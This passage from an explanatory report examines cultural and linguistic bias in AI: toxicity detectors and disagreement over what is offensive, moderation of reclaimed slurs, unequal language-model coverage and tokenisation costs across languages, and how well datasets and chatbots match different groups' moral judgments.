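None of the repairs helped much. Before any repair, the detector scored a toxic comment without any of the words higher than a harmless comment with one 88% of the time, on average. Balancing raised this to 90%, while deletion and substitution lowered it to 86%. Deletion also reduced the detector's F1 score, a common accuracy measure that falls when a detector misses toxic comments or flags harmless ones, from 0.70 to 0.60. Balancing produced one larger gain, from 71% to 82%, but in a cluster of mostly real insults that the model already recognised.

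Deletion probably failed because DistilBERT had learned its associations from its pretraining corpus, before it was trained on Jigsaw's comments. If so, a developer in Lagos who trains a ready-made model on carefully chosen local comments may still end up with somebody else's associations. The experiment also provides little evidence about missing vocabulary, because it included only words that appeared at least 20 times in Jigsaw's data, and the insults that Perspective fails to recognise probably rarely appear there.

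### Do countries disagree about the same comment?

Adding a missing word such as "presstitute" to the training data is fairly simple, and few people would object. It is harder to know what to do when people in different countries all understand a comment but disagree about whether it is offensive.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments on a five-point scale. The comments were all in English and came from Jigsaw's datasets. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions, and ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The Arab countries gave the highest average rating (1.19, where 0 means not offensive at all), followed by Latin America (1.13). Oceania and a group of East and South-East Asian countries that includes China gave the lowest (both 0.80).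 Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the differences between regions but did not remove them.

However, differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, while country explained 2.9% and region 0.7%. Ratings from two people in Cairo will therefore typically differ far more than the average ratings for Egypt and Australia do. Part of the variation between individuals comes from their moral outlook, as participants who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm tended to take more offence.

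The direction of the differences also fits poorly with the idea of a Western standard. People in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to rate comments as less offensive, although this was statistically significant only when Davani and colleagues left out China, whose participants were unusually hard to offend. Perspective's scores correlated best with ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries.

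The study probably understates some differences between countries, because its participants all read and wrote English well and the comments Jigsaw had collected would contain few insults like "presstitute". Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, dealt with the second problem by adding 150 posts each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa to 980 mostly American ones. They found the added posts with the help of local people's lists of hateful words. Five annotators from each of those countries and the United States then decided whether each post was hate speech, and the majority's answer became that country's label.

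The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Australian and British labels matched most often (83.7%), and Singaporean and South African labels least often (74.0%). Annotators in Britain labelled a post that used "pikey", a British slur for Travellers, as hate, but those in Australia did not. Another post complained that Malays act "holier than thou". The Australian and British annotators labelled it as hate, but the Singaporeans, who live alongside a large Malay minority, did not. The Singaporeans may have had the context to see it as an ordinary grumble, or they may have been used to hearing Malays insulted, and the label alone doesn't show which.

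Any two panels of five people will disagree about some posts by chance. Lee and colleagues therefore drew random panels from all 25 annotators of each post, regardless of country, and repeated this 100,000 times. National panels agreed with one another less often than the random panels did, by 2.58 standard deviations on average. With 1,580 posts, one standard deviation can't be much more than a percentage point. Two countries disagree about 21% of posts on average, so most of that disagreement would also have occurred between mixed panels, and nationality adds perhaps two or three percentage points. This fits the finding that individuals matter more than countries.

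Even a large difference between countries wouldn't determine what a platform should do about it. *D3CODE* (2024) collected judgments of offensive language to demonstrate differences between regions and cultures. It cautions that a group's tendency to take more or less offence doesn't necessarily mean that its members should get a different moderation policy.

### How one definition became the common measure

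If people disagree this much, it matters whose judgment a widely used detector applies. Perspective's definition depends partly on whether a comment is likely to drive people out of a discussion, but a joke that drives one person away may keep another reading. Hartmann and colleagues point to evidence that abuse can hold people's attention. In one experiment, removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and toxic conversations on Twitter have attracted more replies than others. Perspective gives a comment the same score whoever reads it, so the annotators' reactions have to represent everyone's.

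The tool spread anyway, for understandable reasons. It appeared after a wave of online harassment, in the year when Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. It was free, responded in a tenth of a second, and eventually covered 18 languages. It detected hate speech poorly in real-world tests, but academic models did worse. Once researchers had built Perspective into popular tests of language models, anyone who wanted to compare results with earlier work had to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 83 papers that used it as a baseline for judging other detectors and 50 that used it to measure how people behave online, in addition to those that used it to filter training data or evaluate language models.

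The definition also spread independently of the tool. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud et al., 2022), a survey by researchers in Delhi, adopts the Google team's wording as its umbrella definition for hate speech, cyberbullying, misogyny, obscenity and more. The researchers chose it freely because they needed one term for a literature full of inconsistent ones, and this was the best known. Their readers may still get the impression that the field agrees on what toxicity is.

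The label covers things that Perspective doesn't measure well. One is hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion and can be polite. Another is political incivility. When other researchers compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score didn't exceed 0.33 at any threshold. It also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation didn't mention.

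In a press release, Jigsaw (2021) called the tool "open source", but it has not released the trained model. Hartmann and colleagues are still asking for the model, and also for the annotation guidelines and a record of the model's versions. Without these, outsiders can measure the gap between Tamilians and Californians but can't find out whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw.

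Unannounced retraining of Perspective substantially changed its toxicity scores. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 newly counted as toxic, and the total number of toxic openings fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark, although the models had not changed. A developer's model could therefore have seemed safer simply because it was tested later.

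This applies to the Tamilian score too, because Jigsaw may have corrected it since 2021. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to check. In its closure notice, Jigsaw attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but these can't be used to score new text.

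Jigsaw's idea of toxicity persists after the service shuts down, because the most popular open replacement, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of thirteen categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing the name that users call it by. Some newer tools, such as Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that take a written policy along with the comment, so whoever writes the policy chooses the definition. In principle, a newspaper in Chennai could now write its own policy.

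### Are language models better moderators?

A written policy helps only if the model can apply it. Reclaimed slurs make this difficult because the same word can be an attack when an outsider says it and a sign of affection or pride within the group it was meant to hurt. A detector that can't tell these uses apart will suppress speech by members of the group it is supposed to protect.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) first asked whether members of a group agree with each other. They chose 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur they call the f-word, and the b-word for women. Six to nine annotators from the relevant community judged each set. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

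Agreement among annotators was low on every question. On whether the use was derogatory, alpha was 0.33 for the b-word, 0.27 for the f-word and 0.19 for the n-word. On whether it was reclaimed at all, alpha was 0.21, 0.10 and −0.03, respectively. Some disagreements came from differences in background knowledge. For example, only one of two annotators took a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé.

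The annotators also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and if its author didn't. For the n-word, Perspective's score for attacks on identity differed from the share of annotators who would want the post reported by an average of 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. Perspective receives only the text, so it can't adjust to the author, and it in effect scores posts containing this word as if outsiders had written them. For the b-word, the difference was slightly smaller if the author was a woman (0.18) than if the author was an outsider (0.22).

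These numbers are small and come from an unusual group of annotators. The researchers recruited them through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and don't claim that the results generalise. They also tested Perspective on posts selected because a related model, Detoxify, had scored them as either highly toxic or not toxic. The low agreement is still worth taking seriously, because the annotators knew the subject and had plenty of time.

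In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then gave the same posts to eight language-model systems, four of them general-purpose (including GPT-4o) and four built for moderation. The systems agreed poorly with the majority of the annotators, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 overall on Cohen's kappa, where again 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the best was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after receiving extra definitions. As a group, the moderation models did no better than the general-purpose ones.

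The scores are weak evidence for Chance and Chang's conclusion that the systems serve Black users worst, though the conclusion may be right. Annotators' agreement on whether a post was reclaimed follows the same order as the scores, highest for the b-word and about chance for the n-word. If members of a community can't agree, the majority's label is nearly random, and even an excellent judge would score near zero against it.

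Some of the failures don't depend on those labels. WildGuard, a free moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers had designed it to screen requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word as hate, although its written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people. A newspaper that chose the model for this definition would have got stricter moderation than the policy describes.

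Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions raised F1 scores for four systems, by between 0.11 and 0.27, and lowered them for two. The models also began to repeat the definitions in their explanations, whatever they decided. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general drop in the scores it gave posts rather than better judgment. But their figures suggest that its judgment also improved slightly, since the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

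Language models are easier to instruct than Perspective, but the eight tested were not reliably better at judging posts. None of the eight is a current model, and the leading systems of late 2026 may well do better, though they would still have to infer who wrote the post. To account for reclaimed language, a moderation system needs information about the author and the conversation, which means collecting data about people who may have good reasons for keeping their identity private.

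### Hate in three languages

Reclaimed slurs show how judgments vary within one country's communities, mostly in American English. Singapore allows a comparison across languages, because people there discuss the same events and groups in English, Chinese and Malay. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, gathered 31 million posts and comments from Facebook, Reddit and YouTube pages focused mainly on Singapore in 2025. Of these, 1.76 million mentioned one of eleven groups, such as Muslims, migrant workers or people from mainland China. A language model classified 3,323 of those as hateful, of which 1,584 were in English, 1,336 in Chinese and 403 in Malay.

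The languages differed most in whom people attacked. Hateful comments in English targeted many groups, most often Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people. Those in Chinese centred on tensions between Chinese Singaporeans and mainlanders, and those in Malay on religion and LGBTQ people. The reasons people gave were more similar. The most common moral theme in all three languages was purity or degradation, which appeared in 55% of hateful comments in English, 59% in Chinese and 75% in Malay. Appeals to group loyalty were also common, and complaints about unfairness were less common.

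Ferrara summarises the differences with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two classifications are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Language had a value of 0.25 with target, 0.15 with the kind of threat a group was claimed to pose, 0.08 with moral theme and 0.07 with emotion. If this holds up, a detector that looks for hostile framing, such as describing people as filth or traitors, should work across languages better than one that looks for attacks on particular groups. The list of groups would have to be local, much as the seven-country tweet study found for insults.

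The method may exaggerate how much the languages share. The pipeline machine-translated the Chinese and Malay comments into English, and then one model sorted all the comments into the same short list of moral themes. Either step could lose local shades of meaning. When speakers checked the original comments, their labels matched those from the translations only moderately well (a kappa of 0.56). However, translation errors would also blur differences in the comments' targets, and those differences remained visible. Nearly all the Chinese and Malay comments came from Facebook, so some apparent differences between languages may be differences between platforms.

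The study also tested how well eight open models detect hate. On 211 deliberately difficult comments, the best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached a kappa of only 0.42 with human labels. On a more ordinary sample of 89 comments, its kappa was 0.91 overall, but ranged from 1.00 for English to 0.89 for Chinese and 0.65 for Malay. Because the models disagreed so much on the difficult comments, Ferrara reports only comparisons, not a single figure for how common hate is.

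A platform can't avoid the question this way, because it has to decide whether each comment stays up. If its detector performs like Phi-4, those decisions will be least accurate in Malay.

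## Whose languages get working technology, and what decides it?

Ferrara had both a model that could read Malay and a set of labelled comments to test it on. Most of the world's 6,500 or so languages have neither. Blasi and colleagues tried to measure, with a single number, how well language technology serves all of them. They used results published by 2021, so their scores describe the period before ChatGPT. Their method is still useful because in it they state a choice that people usually leave implicit.

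### People or languages?

The method starts with utility, which is how well a technology performs in a language compared with the best possible performance. If that maximum is unknown, the method uses the best result achieved in any language instead.

utility = performance in the language ÷ best possible performance

Each language then gets a weight, called demand, which depends on its number of speakers, n, raised to a power τ (the Greek letter tau):

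demand = n^τ ÷ (sum of n^τ over all languages)

To get global utility, M_τ, you multiply each language's utility by its demand and add up the results. The total is 0 if nobody benefits and 1 if every language has perfect technology.

If τ is 1, a language with ten times as many speakers as another gets ten times the weight. If τ is 0.5, it gets about three times the weight, and if τ is 0, every language gets the same weight.

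Suppose the world has three languages. A has 900 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, B has 90 million speakers and a utility of 0.5, and C has 10 million speakers and no technology. The last column shows how much global utility would rise if A, B or C had perfect technology.

| τ | Weights of A, B, C | Global utility | Gain from perfecting A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.090, 0.045, 0.010 |
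| 0.5 | 0.70, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.070, 0.111, 0.074 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.033, 0.167, 0.333 |

The same technology scores 0.86 or 0.47 depending on τ, and the language to work on first changes from A to B to C. We can't determine the right τ from data, because the choice depends on whether people or languages should count equally. Both extremes are hard to defend to the people who lose out. With τ at 1, raising A's utility from 0.90 to 0.92 increases the total more than giving all ten million speakers of C perfect technology. With τ at 0, each speaker of C counts 90 times as much as each speaker of A.

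Real languages show the same shift. When Blasi and colleagues weighted by speakers, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish were priorities, although technology already serves them fairly well. At intermediate values, the priorities were languages with many speakers and poor tools, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Near 0, they were languages of small communities, such as Warlpiri in Australia and North Sámi in the Nordic countries.

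The formula also assumes that every language has one standard version that all its speakers understand and accept, which Blasi and colleagues admit is an oversimplification. The assumption sometimes failed where they had finer data. For example, question answering was about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. "Demand" here is only a count of speakers, and nobody asked them what they wanted.

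### The picture before chatbots

Blasi and colleagues applied the measure to six tasks. Translation, question answering and speech synthesis (reading text aloud) serve users directly. The other three are more technical: finding the grammatical structure of a sentence, producing the right form of a word, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Published results for speech synthesis covered more than 630 languages, thanks to a single project, but the quality for most of them was about half that of the best English system. Results for question answering covered 17 languages.

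Translation from English scored 0.25 with τ at 1 and about 0.005 with τ at 0. Both figures understate how well the systems performed. The "best possible" score came from translation between Serbian and Croatian, which are so similar that few other pairs could score as high. Published results covered only 101 languages and the rest counted as zero, so the 0.005 mostly reflects how few languages researchers had tested.

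Translating between two languages other than English nearly always worked best by translating into English first, and often there was no other way. For a Greek reader, for example, a Chinese page would be translated into English and then into Greek. The quality of the result depended on what researchers had built for English.

Blasi and colleagues compared how well a language's number of speakers and the size of its speakers' economy predict the number of papers about it. They estimated the size of the economy by giving each community a share of national GDP equal to its share of the population, so Nahuatl speakers, who make up 1.3% of Mexico's people, got 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. GDP was clearly the better predictor. But the two predictors are strongly correlated, and the estimate assigns Nahuatl speakers the average Mexican income, which is probably too high.

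Comparing German with Malayalam, a language of southern India, shows the mismatch without any modelling. By their figures, each language has about 30 million speakers who don't know English. In the translation research they collected, 25 studies covered translation from German into English and 33 covered English into German, but none covered Malayalam in either direction.

Academic rewards don't correct this. The number of languages in a paper did not predict how often other researchers cited it, so a researcher who tests a method on ten languages does much more work for no visible gain in citations.

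### Where the effort goes now

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted models and datasets instead of papers. They used archived copies, from 2020 to 2025, of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and matched what they found to 6,003 languages. To measure inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every language had the same number of models and close to 1 if one language had them all. It came to 0.910. Many models claim to cover dozens of languages, which can make coverage look better than it is, and leaving these out raised the coefficient to 0.966. (The two figures come from counting in two ways, so the difference between them is not a trend.)

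When languages are ranked by number of models, the numbers fall fairly steadily at first, with a language twice as far down the list having a little over half as many. The drop becomes much steeper near rank 116, which is held by Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. After that, a language twice as far down the list has less than a third as many. Nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of a state or an international body, so they have schools, publishers and government offices that produce text.

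Speaker numbers only partly explain how many models a language has. Among languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers as another tends to have only about twice as many models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models.

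Occhini and colleagues caution that a model on Hugging Face shows that someone tried to support a language, not that the model works. A count of these models also misses those that companies don't share, including the ones behind the most popular chatbots.

Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divides between languages are "widening exponentially", which seems too strong. English has gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom gain about four. But the gap in absolute numbers would grow even if every language doubled its total and all shares stayed the same, and they describe the distribution as stable, with the same languages at the top each year. Their better evidence concerns English alone, which has roughly ten times as many models as the pattern for other languages predicts. They call English over-resourced because much of that surplus probably benefits nobody.

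### Money, governments and Bibles

Companies mostly build for languages with enough paying customers. In BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech's Language Models*, a set of interviews with South Asian practitioners, Leki Choden, who works in technology in Bhutan, says the national language, Dzongkha, has under a million speakers and so isn't commercially viable. Aindriya Barua, who built a hate-speech detector for Indian languages, thinks a shortage of text no longer explains the lack of working tools in India, because so many people now write online in regional languages. Barua blames a lack of political will and says the people who would build tools for their own communities seldom have the money.

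Public support can make up for a small market. Finnish, Inari Sámi and North Sámi have far more models than their speaker numbers would predict, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. National wealth alone doesn't guarantee that a country's languages have models. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of Australia's.

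In one of their regressions, the strongest predictor of how many models a language has was whether it had a Bible translation, ahead of its number of speakers. A Bible translation gives developers a long text that they can match verse by verse with other languages. Personal enthusiasm also plays a part. In 2013, Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, when Somali and Igbo had none.

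In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) offer the broader explanation that today's gaps continue colonial hierarchies. They scored 7,613 languages on their strength in daily life and their presence online. About 2,000, or 27%, were above the median in daily life and below it online, mostly in Africa, Asia and the Indigenous Americas. They call these languages "Invisible Giants" and say they have millions of speakers, but most of the world's languages are small, so many that score above the median in daily life may have far fewer.

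The geography fits explanations based on colonial history, present-day wealth, or which governments pay for language technology, and we can't tell them apart from a map. Colonial history may also be part of the reason some governments have less to spend.

### How well do the leading models work?

Recent tests of quality are more encouraging than counts of effort. The broadest is *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), from RWS, a company that sells language services. The team had 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, translate English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three other language models then rated each result against the original, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

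For the ten languages with the fewest resources, the average score rose from 0.33 for the earliest models to 0.51 for the latest, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for well-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.49 to 0.34.

Part of this is a ceiling effect, as Burkert and colleagues point out, because a score of 0.82 leaves little room to improve. But the weaker group still improved faster relative to its initial shortfall, making up about 27% of it, compared with about 17% for the well-resourced languages.

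The gap between languages remains large. Averaged over all the models, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. A language's average score correlates strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of its share of the web text in Common Crawl, and strict quality filters can further reduce the text available. Maltese is the main exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having very little web text. Burkert and colleagues suggest that its status as an official EU language helped, since it brings professional translations and steady funding.

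A round trip can flatter a model, because an error on the way out may cancel an error on the way back. Other tests point the same way, however:

- **Translation.** In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 out of 100 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the low-resource sequences.
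- **Medicine.** In *HealMed* (2026), companies' closed models averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. No open or specialised medical model averaged more than 60%.
- **Longer tasks.** *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Allowed three attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 9.1 percentage points fewer tasks in ten other languages than in English. When it had to succeed on all three attempts, the gap was 17.5 points.
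- **Using websites.** *LoWAgent* (2026), which includes GPT-6, also found that agents did worse in low-resource languages than in English, and that open models lost much more than closed ones.

Some of the loss in quality comes from using any language other than English. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) kept each question the same and changed only the language of the passage that contained the answer. Quality fell by an average of 0.077 across 16 languages. Most of that loss also occurred in Portuguese, which has plenty of text, and the extra loss beyond Portuguese was only 0.016.

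The gap in quality seems to be closing, at least for the best models and the languages that researchers test. The gap in effort is growing in absolute terms, though perhaps not in relative terms. Both can happen because one large model can improve in a hundred languages without anybody building a model specifically for any of them.

Hardly anyone can check these improvements for most languages. Occhini and colleagues estimate that beyond about rank 196, a language is more likely than not to have no benchmark. The best results also come from closed models. A clinic that wants to give medical advice in Zulu gets much better answers from a closed model, but it can't inspect or retrain the model, and the company may replace it at any time, so the better service doesn't give Zulu speakers any more say over the technology.

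### Paying more for the same sentence

Even when a model works well in a language, using it may cost more. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, which range from a fraction of a character to a whole word, and companies generally charge developers per token. A program called a tokeniser does the splitting. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, explain how developers usually build its vocabulary from a sample of text:

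1. The vocabulary starts with single characters.
2. The program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often and adds the combined pair as a new token.
3. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full.

In "she shakes shoes", for instance, "s" and "h" soon merge into "sh". If the sample is mostly English, the vocabulary fills up with English words and word parts, while Amharic words stay split into many small pieces.

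The tokenisation premium is the number of tokens that a sentence needs in some language divided by the number its English translation needs. Churchill and Skiena measured it on 997 translated sentences for three generations of OpenAI's tokenisers:

| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Armenian | 10.04 | 10.02 | 1.80 |
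| Shan (Myanmar) | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, still had a premium of 5.91 with GPT-4o. Serval (2026) reports in *The Invisible Language Tax* that the GPT-5 family uses the same tokeniser. On the six current tokenisers that Serval could test fully, the median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, and even French needed at least 1.31 times as many. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, needed 2.4 times as many tokens as English with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.3 times as many with the French company Mistral's tokeniser, the lowest and highest of the six.

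A premium of 5.91 affects speed and capacity as well as price. An answer in Amharic takes about six times as long to generate as the same answer in English, and a model with a fixed input limit can process only about a sixth as much text at once.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) estimates that a service handling a million requests a month with GPT-5 would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic figure is too high because Somide compares tokens per word, and languages differ in how many words they use to say the same thing. Comparing tokens per sentence would put it nearer $1.1 million.

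The same method understates the premium for Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. It gives 1.85, whereas Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found 3.14 with the same tokeniser on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't be the cause. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) points to Yoruba's accent marks and to how much of each language the vocabulary covers.

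High token premiums result partly from developers' choices. Somide found that the Amharic premium is about two thirds lower with Google's Gemma 4 than with GPT-5. In an experiment with small tokenisers trained on French and English, Serval raised the French share of the training sample from zero to a quarter, and the French premium fell from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising the share further helped French very little and meant that English text needed more tokens.

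A vocabulary has limited space, so improving it for one language can make it worse for another. Serval's French tokeniser uses 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's for French, but over 30% more for German. Câmara, who runs a Brazilian AI company, found that a vocabulary built from Portuguese beat every global tokeniser on 11 of 13 African, Asian and American languages written in the Latin alphabet. On some other scripts, it failed to recognise up to half of the text.

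### Neglect or imposition?

A complete lack of tools is neglect rather than imposition, and it may not even be neglect if the speakers don't want any. Occhini and colleagues stress that their index of which languages are ready for AI doesn't show whether a community wants AI.

Tokenisers come closer to imposition. Developers build a tokeniser's vocabulary largely from one group's text and apply it to everyone who uses the model, and an Amharic speaker can't change it. A developer in Addis Ababa can avoid the worst of the cost by choosing Gemma, if Gemma is good enough for the job. Someone using a finished app doesn't have that choice and probably doesn't know it exists.

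A lack of working technology could also push people into a dominant language. Khanna and Li describe a loop in which a model works badly in a language, so people who speak that language write in another one online. That leaves less text for training, and the next model is worse. Young people may then decide that they need the dominant language to earn a living. Each step is plausible, but Khanna and Li have no data over time, so they can't show that the loop occurs. The rising scores for low-resource languages suggest that, so far, better models have more than made up for any loss of text. Churchill and Skiena add that text is also scarce because many people choose to write in English to reach more readers.

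People have less choice when a service is essential. BehanBox's interview with Choden gives the example of flood warnings in Bhutan. If an automatic system sends them only in a national language that a remote community doesn't fully understand, people there have to cope with it or miss the warning. Even this dominant language has under a million speakers and is badly served by global standards.

Getting language technology can also put pressure on speakers to change how they write and speak. Anyone building a tool for a language that varies from valley to valley has to choose a spelling and a dialect. Burkert and colleagues left Kurdish out of their benchmark because it has two competing standards and two writing systems, and they acknowledge that their criteria favour languages with institutional support. Developers who want good benchmark scores therefore have less reason to work on Kurdish,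 and Kurdish speakers would have to settle on one standard to meet the criteria. Choden worries that young people who use AI tools will adjust their speech so that the tools can process it, and lose the way they grew up speaking.

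## Whose moral and social judgments do datasets and chatbots match?

A chatbot can write correct Spanish or Malay and still judge people's conduct by another society's norms. To measure whose judgments language systems match, Santy and colleagues asked volunteers to judge items that datasets and models had already labeled. By May 2023, they had collected 16,299 judgments from 1,096 people in 87 countries.

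Half of the 600 items came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday actions (such as "Questioning your sexual orientation") rated for how acceptable they are, and half from Dynahate, a dataset of posts labelled as hateful or not. The team favoured items on which people were likely to disagree. It recruited participants through LabintheWild, a website that shows people how their answers compare with those of an AI system and of people like themselves, instead of paying them.

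The volunteers stated their country, age, education and other characteristics. For each group, the team averaged the ratings of each item and correlated those averages with the dataset's labels or a model's outputs. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The team did this for both datasets and for five models: Delphi, which makes moral judgments; the hate-speech detectors Perspective, Rewire and HateRoBERTa; and GPT-4, which did both tasks. The table shows the results for acceptability, with volunteers grouped by where they had lived longest. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

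| Region | Judgments | Agreement within group | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian heritage | 528 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
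| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models skew Western, but their results only partly support this. Social Chemistry matches volunteers from English-speaking countries best (0.76) and those from Latin America worst (0.45). However, it matches volunteers from Confucian-heritage countries almost as well as those from English-speaking countries, and better than those from Protestant or Catholic Europe, which are also Western. GPT-4 matched the English-speaking and Confucian-heritage groups equally well. When the team grouped people by where they currently lived, GPT-4 matched the Confucian-heritage group slightly better than the English-speaking group (0.77 against 0.73).

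Because the items were in English, the volunteers from Seoul or Tallinn were people who read English and enjoy online studies, and they may judge behaviour differently from their neighbours.

The English-speaking group's lead is larger for hate speech. Dynahate's labels had a correlation of 0.70 with ratings from English-speaking countries and at most 0.47 with those from any other region. Perspective matched no group well (0.33 for English-speaking countries), and among ethnic groups it matched white volunteers worst. Santy and colleagues suggest that datasets take on the outlook of their annotators. Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly white, college-educated American women, and Dynahate's were mostly white British women.

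### How small groups distort the comparison

The Latin American volunteers gave 281 judgments on 300 items, so their "average" rating of an item is usually one person's opinion, while the average for English-speaking countries combines about 28 opinions. A single rating reflects a lot of chance and personal taste, which lowers its correlation with anything else. Much of that variation cancels out in an average of 28.

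A standard formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If *k* people rate each item and their agreement is α, the reliability of their average is

reliability = kα ÷ (1 + (k − 1)α)

and the correlation that researchers observe is the underlying correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Suppose that both groups really match Social Chemistry equally well, at 0.77. With 28 ratings per item and an agreement of 0.51, the English-speaking group would show a correlation of 0.76. With one rating per item and an agreement of 0.33, the Latin American group would show 0.44. These are almost exactly the published figures. For Dynahate, the same calculation predicts 0.33 for Latin America, and the study found 0.39.

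The formula is only approximate here. It predicts about 0.6 for the Confucian-heritage group, which reached 0.75. It also treats disagreement within a group as noise, though people from a dozen Latin American countries may hold different views. So 0.45 is poor evidence that Latin Americans disagree with the dataset, but the calculation doesn't show that they agree with it.

The same doubt affects the study's other rankings. Santy and colleagues grouped volunteers in eight ways, including by age, education and religion. Each time, the group with the most judgments also correlated most strongly with Social Chemistry. This may be because the typical volunteer resembles the dataset's annotators or because data from larger groups is less noisy, and probably both contribute. Some of the striking exceptions are even less reliable. GPT-4's hate-speech judgments correlated at 0.75 with those of people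 living in Baltic countries, but that figure is based on 14 judgments.

Santy and colleagues acknowledge that small groups limit how far the results generalise and that averages can hide differences between individuals. Their study shows that datasets and models match some groups' ratings more closely than others', but its evidence for any particular order among the smaller groups is much weaker.

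### Asking a chatbot survey questions

GPT-4 is more than three years old, so its scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. Collecting new ratings for every new model would be slow, so most researchers instead compare a model's answers with those people have already given to international surveys. They use the term "cultural alignment" for how closely a model's answers match those of people in a given country.

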